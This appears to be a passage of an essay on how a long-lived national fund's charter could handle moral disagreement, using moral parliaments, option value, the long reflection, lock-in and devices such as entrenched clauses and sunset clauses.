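This is positive once N passes 99,000. A theory she thinks almost certainly false then decides every choice about large populations.

Mogensen points out that someone who sees no value in creating happy people but thinks it bad to create miserable ones should also care enormously about the far future. Tay-Sachs, a fatal disease of infancy, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, there would be more than 30 billion cases among 10^16 future people. This theory gives priority to preventing misery, while total utilitarianism gives priority to preventing extinction, so a parliament that defers to the theories with the highest stakes may still be unable to decide what to do.

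The more basic problem is that nobody knows whether the utilitarian's scores should be 100 times larger. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 100 doesn't change which options come out best, so we can't work out from the theory itself how its units compare with another theory's.

One solution is to rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between two chosen outcomes, such as extinction and the best possible future, is the same for every theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this leads to absurd results. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For a theory with no upper limit on value, the best possible future became correspondingly better. Under this method, someone would then have had to give that theory less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices that had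 not changed.

They also show how much the method matters. They give equal confidence to three utilitarian theories: one with no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, one with limits on both, and one with a limit only on how good it can be. A cautious policy gives a 5 percent chance of the best future, a 90 percent chance of a comfortable one and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious policy gives a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future.

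If all three theories have the same distance between extinction and the best future, the cautious policy scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, where extinction counts as 0. If the theories instead have the same statistical spread, the two policies score close to each other. If the theories are compared in pairs, by asking where they seem to agree, the ambitious policy scores much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill decline to draw a strong conclusion, which seems right.

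### A parliament of theories

In 2009, Bostrom proposed a way to avoid these comparisons. A person who is unsure about ethics imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain over what she should do. Each delegate compares options only by their own theory, so nobody has to convert one theory's units into another's.

In the example with three theories, suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery puts one theory in charge, with odds equal to its share of seats. The utilitarian delegates can then expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. They would reject the mixture, which gives them only 50. But if the money can be divided, they could agree to put a quarter of it into research and the rest into the mixture:

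| Theory | Expected score from the lottery | Score from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 58 | 62.5 |
| Fairness to the poor | 36 | 43.75 |
| Respect for nature | 37 | 50 |

All three do better than under the lottery, and multiplying the utilitarian scores by 100 would not change the deal. This insensitivity to scale is also the main objection to the method. If extinction would destroy 10^16 good lives, a utilitarian will say that the delegates reached a compromise by ignoring how much is at stake. The deal also depends on what happens if the talks fail, as in any bargain.

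An imaginary parliament suits a person who is unsure, but members of the real parliament may each be certain and still disagree. They would need to bargain on behalf of actual citizens, whose support the charter also needs to last.

### Resistance to the charter

A narrow theory may require more than citizens will accept. When Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save if it cared equally about all generations, he found the answer "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest", as Mogensen recalls. The rule for the fund's payout can be even harsher. With a return of 3 percent, a δ of 0 and an η of 1, it requires the managers to reinvest the full 3 percent every year and never pay anything out.

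Mogensen also recounts Cowen's argument that utilitarians may have to support moving money from the poor to the rich. The rich earn higher returns on their wealth, so the transfer could speed up growth, which might eventually benefit enough people to outweigh the harm to the poor. Mogensen notes several doubts about this, including evidence that inequality slows growth. A government that followed such advice would also find it hard to explain the policy to the poor people whose money it took.

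Opposition reduces the good that a charter can do, even if its theory is correct. Suppose opponents have a 2 percent chance each year of repealing a narrow charter and a 0.5 percent chance of repealing a broad one. Over 200 years, the narrow charter would stay in force for an average of about 48 years and the broad one for about 126. The narrow charter would have to do 2.6 times as much good each year to do the same total good. Its supporters could make it harder to repeal, but that would give citizens who already think it unfair a second grievance.

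People may also reject a good decision because they had no part in it. Cosmos Institute argues that answers reached through public debate have a standing that a theorist's calculation lacks, because other people could object and propose alternatives. A utilitarian can rightly reply that debate has often produced terrible answers, but she still needs officials to carry out her policy and voters to leave it in place for two centuries.

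### What breadth costs

A broad charter also has drawbacks, most obviously vagueness. If its managers must promote health, fairness, culture and nature, they can defend almost any spending, and they or the courts end up making the real choices.

Vagueness can be deliberate and useful. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes research on why people leave gaps in contracts. Sometimes they expect a third party, such as a judge, to know more when a dispute arises than they do at signing. The parliament could leave the meaning of "fairness" open for the same reason. But the paper also lists strategic behaviour as a cause of gaps, and a party might prefer vague words because it expects to appoint the judges.

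Breadth also tends to preserve the present arrangement if the fund may change course only when nearly every value system agrees. In 1800, such a rule would have blocked spending on the abolition of slavery wherever slaveholders had a say. Hardly anyone thinks the present world is close to ideal, so preserving it isn't neutral. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks on which a disaster is under way today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species, socialists to extreme inequality, and many religious people to widespread unbelief.

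A charter built from shared values won't cover some questions, such as the treatment of animals. Mogensen cites Norwood and Lusk's judgment that caged laying hens and most pigs on US farms have lives not worth living. The US keeps about 340 million laying hens and slaughters about 115 million pigs a year. If the charter leaves out animals because citizens disagree about them, the fund will probably invest in these farms like any other investor.

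Moral theories also disagree about how many people there should be. Suppose a country has 20 million people whose lives score 8 on average, and the fund pays child allowances that lead to another million people with lives at 6. Total well-being rises by 6 million, so a total utilitarian approves. The average falls to 7.9, so someone who cares about average well-being objects. Someone who thinks a new life makes the world better only if it scores above 7 counts the result as a loss of 1 million. All three want to help families, but that doesn't settle which of them is right, and refusing the allowances would also affect the population.

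The fund may be able to put off some of these questions. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* doubted that theories of the ideal future matter in practice yet, since most of them would support the same work now. That is plausible for preventing pandemics, but hens are in cages today, and theories that disagree about animals already disagree about whether to help them. The charter could at least name the questions it leaves open, say who will decide them, and state what the fund will do in the meantime. Members who care about animals or population size would then know what they were accepting when they voted for it.

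## Leaving later generations able to revise the choice

Members who can't agree about animals, population or the payout might still agree to let their successors decide. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill says that people with different values need a "convergent goal", which could be a long period of reflection before any irreversible step. Wiblin and Harris give the example of Immanuel Kant, who argued early for democracy and international cooperation but also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races were worth more than others. People today are probably making mistakes as bad as Kant's, and a charter that nobody could change would preserve them.

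### Who wants to keep the choice open

People with many different values can support keeping the choice revisable, for different reasons. A utilitarian expects later people to know more about what makes lives go well, a follower of Jefferson thinks the dead have no right to rule the living, and a small political party hopes to win the next vote. The power to change a policy later is also useful for almost any aim.

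People who are certain of an answer have less reason to want later generations to be able to revise it. Someone who believes that God has settled a question gains nothing by reopening it, and someone who thinks forced labour is always wrong does not want a future majority to reconsider. A party that has a majority now and expects to lose it would also rather lock in its policies while it can. On Scanlon's test, a citizen of 2150 can object to a charter she cannot change, but a labourer whom a changed charter would enslave has a much stronger objection to allowing the change. So revisability is close to a universal aim only for questions on which informed people still disagree.

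If later generations may change every clause of a charter, one of them may vote to make the charter unchangeable. A parliament that wants every later generation to have a choice must therefore prevent any of them from taking it away, which requires making at least one clause hard to change.

### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later, when one may know more. Suppose the fund could pay for either a harbour or a nature reserve on a coastal marsh. Dredging for the harbour would kill the marsh, and the reserve would come with a permanent treaty, so either choice rules out the other. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Members are 60 percent confident that the harbour is the right choice, so building it now has an expected value of 60.

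They could instead wait 30 years, at a cost of 10 in lost trade and upkeep. Let L be the chance that by then their successors will have learned which choice is right. If they haven't, they will build the harbour anyway. The value of waiting is

L × 100 + (1 − L) × 60 − 10

This is more than 60 when L is above 25 percent. In general, if p is the members' confidence in their favourite, G the value of getting the choice right and c the cost of waiting, it pays to wait when

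L > c / ((1 − p) × G)

| Confidence in the harbour | Value of building now | Chance of learning at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Above 20% |
| 60% | 60 | Above 25% |
| 80% | 80 | Above 50% |
| 90% | 90 | Never |

Those harmed by waiting are often not the ones who decide to wait. Hens, for example, stay in cages while a parliament considers how animals should be treated. Some options also disappear unless somebody pays to keep them. If the last speakers of the hill dialect die during the 30 years, later citizens can no longer choose to preserve it, so a parliament that wants to leave the question open has to fund schooling in the dialect now.

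### Learning what one values

Decision theorists have known since the 1960s that, under fairly broad conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem about values. It applies to someone who has described their best option only roughly and could stop to distinguish different versions of it.

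Suppose a member values a clause to "support the hill villages" at 50. If she thought harder, she could distinguish between two versions of it, paying for schools that teach in the dialect and restoring old houses. Under the vague clause, the managers are equally likely to do either. She thinks there is an even chance that she would value both at 50 and an even chance that she would value one at 70 and the other at 30. If she votes now, she can expect 50. If she thinks first and then picks the better version, she can expect 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

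The theorem generalises this. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give the two versions after reflection, and q the chance that the vague option would have turned out to be the first version. Then on average

max(u₁, u₂) > q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

because the better of two unequal things is always worth more than a mixture of them. The proof needs these conditions:

- Her present valuation of the option equals the average valuation she expects to have after reflection.
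- She thinks the two versions might differ in value.
- Both versions are possible, and she will be able to choose between them.
- Reflection costs nothing.

If each round of reflection has a downside and helps less than the one before, she should continue as long as the next round's benefit is at least as large as its downside. For example, if successive rounds have benefits of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 and each has a downside of 2, she should stop after three, with a net gain of 11.5.

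London and Mohseni also apply the idea to bargaining. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange and prepare to fight over it or cut it in half. When they think about why they want it, they realize that the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, so both can have everything they want. Two arborists would have gained nothing, because the improvement depends on the parties valuing the parts differently. This is a good reason for the parliament to ask each party exactly what it wants from a clause before anyone votes on it.

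The theorem is a weaker argument for letting successors overrule the charter, because London and Mohseni model a person who specifies more precisely what she already cares about, and they set aside experiences that change what someone wants. Citizens in 2150 will be different people with different starting points. The first condition also fails if a member expects later opinion to change for bad reasons. If she thinks propaganda will make people despise the hill villages, her present valuation will be higher than the one she expects later, and the theorem no longer implies that she should wait.

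### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known plan for waiting on a large scale. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend a long time working out what it wants, a period Ord calls the Long Reflection, before trying to achieve its potential. During this period, people could go on living their lives, but they would avoid bold, irreversible steps, such as redesigning human biology, until they were confident about the broad direction. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time if humanity lasts for billions of years.

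MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposed practical experiments. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his proposals for diverse societies with fairly free migration between them, so that people could show which societies they preferred by moving. No culture would be allowed to become strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require limits on each country's population. The post points out that these ideas conflict, because a country at its limit would have to turn migrants away. Migration can also be a misleading measure of which society is better. A society whose people have no children and live a little more comfortably may attract migrants from one that raises children, though the first could not survive without the second.

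The same post argues that people might think worse during a long pause. People who misunderstand the world lose out in war and trade. Without those pressures, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because they shame unbelievers. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to win resources. The post admits that Ord's plan does not clearly require an end to growth, so this objection is strongest against a strict version of the plan.

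The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that irreversible change is normal. Within decades, many small choices add up to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more power than stopping a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. Generations raised in a static world might also come to see it as ideal, and if a small group could veto ending it, it might last forever.

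In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker also argues that people might have to create a global government to remove the risk of nuclear war before the reflection could begin, but whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to consider. Under the plan, some 500 generations would also have to give up gains for the sake of people they will never meet. Any group that expected a large reward for settling the galaxy first would have a reason to break the agreement to wait, and others who foresaw this would have a reason to break it sooner.

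These objections are strongest against a worldwide pause and much weaker against a rule that slows down only a few irreversible decisions. A parliament can put off dredging a marsh for 30 years without halting change in the rest of society.

MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version. People can work toward a viatopia without knowing what the ideal future is, just as a teenager who does not know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill extends Rawls's idea of primary goods to whole societies, and suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants people to preserve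 a wide range of possible futures and to let better arguments win over time.

MacAskill wrote this list, which he presents as provisional, with the arrival of AI far more capable than people in mind, but most of it would also suit a mineral fund. One item is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so even a society designed for open-mindedness would protect something from change.

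### Whether reflection brings agreement

People who propose waiting often hope that more time to think will bring agreement. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it will bring enough agreement. They ask whether most people with power would reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If it is right, careful thinkers have something to converge on. But the truth might strike most people as strange, and they might not care about it. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people who don't want to change can avoid learning the truth, as someone may skip a lecture about giving to charity. Other philosophers think that someone can believe an act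 is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In that case, everyone could learn the truth and carry on as before, as many people do who already believe they should give more.

If moral realism is false, people may not even have a shared target. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is right for someone to promote depends on her own preferences or idealised values. They argue that ethics has too many "free parameters", meaning choices that facts and logic do not settle. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has had. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to let reflection change their present views. People who choose differently can reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake.

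Many people also don't want to act on the values they would hold if they were wiser. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner may suspect that after enough years of reflection he would no longer think his partner deserved special treatment, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it looks. People judge history by the values they inherited from it, so they tend to see improvement whichever way values moved. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because of who won wars or which societies grew rich, and the World Values Survey has found countries moving apart on several of those values since 1981. A total utilitarian might not see steady progress, because smaller families have meant fewer lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that more than a billion people would now live in the United States if American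 women had gone on having at least four children each.

These arguments set a very high standard because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach a future close to the best possible. A much lower standard is enough for a fund. If thirty years of debate persuaded most citizens that hens can suffer, the wait would be worthwhile even if they never agreed about the best possible experience.

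### Parfit's mountain

Parfit was more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that Kantianism, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism, which philosophers usually treat as rivals, agree when properly stated. He thought Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. He argued that these are the principles that would make things go best, which rule consequentialists recommend, and that they also pass Scanlon's test because nobody could reasonably reject them.

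If Parfit is right, we can expect some of the parliament's disagreements to shrink as people think longer. But he had to revise each theory before they agreed, and Scanlon and other philosophers who commented on the book did not accept that the result fairly represented their views. The argument also does not cover total utilitarians who judge each act separately, or people who start from virtue or religion. Parfit thought secular ethics was still a young subject, which makes its current disagreements weaker evidence against his view.

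Surveys of philosophers give his hope little support so far. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020, and consequentialism, deontology (which puts duties first) and virtue ethics each attracted between 30 and 40 percent. Respondents agreed more about particular cases. For example, 63 percent would turn a runaway trolley away from five people so that it kills one instead, and 13 percent would not. As with the discount rate, people with different theories often give the same practical answer. Philosophers may also overstate their differences, since disagreeing with colleagues helps their careers more than agreeing does.

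Expertise does not seem to stop arbitrary factors from influencing people's moral views. In experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. Two groups that reflect equally carefully could reach different conclusions because they considered the questions in a different order.

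Experiments on discussion show that ordinary people's views can move closer together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind that uses a group's opinions to draft a statement they might all accept, then revises it after they criticise it. It helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, and left groups less divided. In a representative British sample, groups shifted in the same direction on some topics. The revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, though they gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified. The groups were agreeing on a paragraph about policy, which is a much smaller step than agreeing on what matters in life.

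The people someone deliberates with also affect what they conclude. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, each with people from their own city. Within each group people came to agree more, but the two cities moved further apart. If each party in the parliament reflects on its own for 30 years, the parties may end up disagreeing more than they did at the start.

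### The case for binding successors

The best reason to bind later majorities is that some of them will want to do terrible things. A right against torture is of little use if a government can repeal it whenever it wants to torture someone. People also need to be able to rely on promises. A family will not move to a village for its school if parliament may close the school next year.

Leaving values open can look irresponsible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill observes that liberals and fascists would each not want to risk a future takeover by the other. The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, would have had good reason to want protections that no later ruler could set aside. Pope Innocent III's crusade against them killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe.

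The harbour example can include this danger. Let m be the chance that during the 30 years a faction takes control of the decision and makes the wrong choice. The chance of learning now has to satisfy

L > 25% + 1.5 × m

If m is 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile only when L is above 40 percent. If m is 30 percent or more, waiting is never worthwhile. Members who trust their successors less should therefore commit to more now, even if they are no surer of their own values.

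But a faction can also use a binding rule to make its own choices hard to undo. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote. That was enough to replace the constitution under the existing rules, and the new constitution required a two-thirds vote to change many important laws.

Forethought's essay adopts a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. This can happen without a law forbidding change, if everyone with the power to change the feature will almost certainly choose not to. Lock-in can also build up gradually. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill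 warns that a few minimal moral rules could grow into a much fuller lock-in by similar steps.

Until now, death and misunderstanding have limited how long anyone could control an institution. Franklin could not tell the court in 1902 whom he wanted as managers. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove this limit. A government could train a system to enforce its constitution and keep copies of the original version to check later ones against, as if judges could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. The founders' instructions, including any errors in them, would survive much better than Franklin's did.

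Making a clause hard to repeal also weakens a common defence of present governments. Schmidt and Barrett discuss the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that a government does not rule over future people, because they can repeal whatever it enacts. The harder a clause is to repeal, the less this is true, and the more its drafters owe their successors a justification.

### How the devices have worked

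Constitutions use entrenched clauses, which are harder to change than ordinary laws. The US Constitution used one to protect the slave trade, barring any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving it power over slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Germany's 1949 constitution entrenched better principles by forbidding any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. That ban still stands, while legislators have amended other parts of the constitution more than 60 times.

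Making a constitution hard to amend does not guarantee that it will last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions typically last about 19 years, the same period after which Jefferson thought a constitution should expire. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, presumably because people who can amend a constitution have less need to replace it.

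A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired in 1801 under such a clause. But legislators often renew these laws once the people who use them have grown attached to them. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

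A review date requires people to consider whether to change a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. New York's constitution has voters decide every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it, and in 2017 more than four in five voted no. They may have liked the constitution or feared what a convention would do. A review can also end the requirement to decide again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

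Some governments appoint an official to speak for later generations. In Wales, a 2015 law created a future generations commissioner, who can examine how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations. Public bodies must follow these unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Ministers also cited its cost, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered. That year, a High Court judge described the law's duties as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let a child use them to challenge a school closure.

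Other such offices have not lasted. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary had a separate ombudsman for future generations from 2008, but in 2012 it merged the post into a general ombudsman's office and reduced its powers. An office for future generations depends on politicians who answer to current voters.

### An amendment clause for the fund

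Over 200 years, almost any lock will face a hostile majority. Suppose the country holds an election every four years, and each time there is a 10 percent chance that a party that wants to wreck the charter wins two thirds of the seats. The chance that it succeeds at some point depends on how many parliaments in a row must vote for the change:

| Two-thirds votes required | Chance of repeal within 200 years |
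|---|---|
| One parliament | 99.5% |
| Two in a row | 36% |
| Three in a row | 4% |

The real figures for two and three would be higher, because a party that wins once can often change the rules in its favor before the next election. The strongest lock would delay good reforms too, so the parliament should use it for very little. The best candidates are the bans on slavery and torture, limited to the cases on which members agree, such as electric shocks. Rules on caning and solitary confinement can stay in ordinary law. The amendment clause needs the same protection as the bans, or a single hostile parliament could lower the threshold and then repeal the bans.

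The division of the fund between the early and late accounts suits the middle level, which lets two parliaments in a row change it. If a single parliament could reopen the division after 30 years, the party that discounts at 1 percent would have about 74 percent of what it cares about at risk, compared with only 41 percent for the party that discounts at 3 percent. The party with the lower rate would probably not sign without some protection. But if citizens find after a century that the late account holds most of the money, they should be able to change the split without a revolution.

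Rules on which the parties are divided, such as whether to invest in factory farms or makers of nuclear weapons, could be put to a vote every 30 years, about the time it takes for half of the adults to die. Members also have to decide what happens to a rule if neither side wins a majority. If a ban on factory farms lapses by default, its opponents have the advantage because they only have to block renewal. Its supporters have a similar advantage against repeal if the ban continues by default. The parliament could divide this advantage by letting some bans lapse and others continue. It could also have a citizens' assembly, drawn by lot from every region, debate each rule before the vote, so that people do not hear only from their own side.

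A commissioner would be most useful for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as dredging the marsh. She could be allowed to postpone such a project until after the next election, but not to forbid it. To avoid what happened to the Israeli and Hungarian offices, the charter could give her a fixed share of the payout and a term that runs past the next election, and allow the post to be abolished only if two parliaments in a row vote to do so. It should also specify who appoints her successor if the body that appointed her no longer exists, since Boston had to go to court over a similar gap in Franklin's will.
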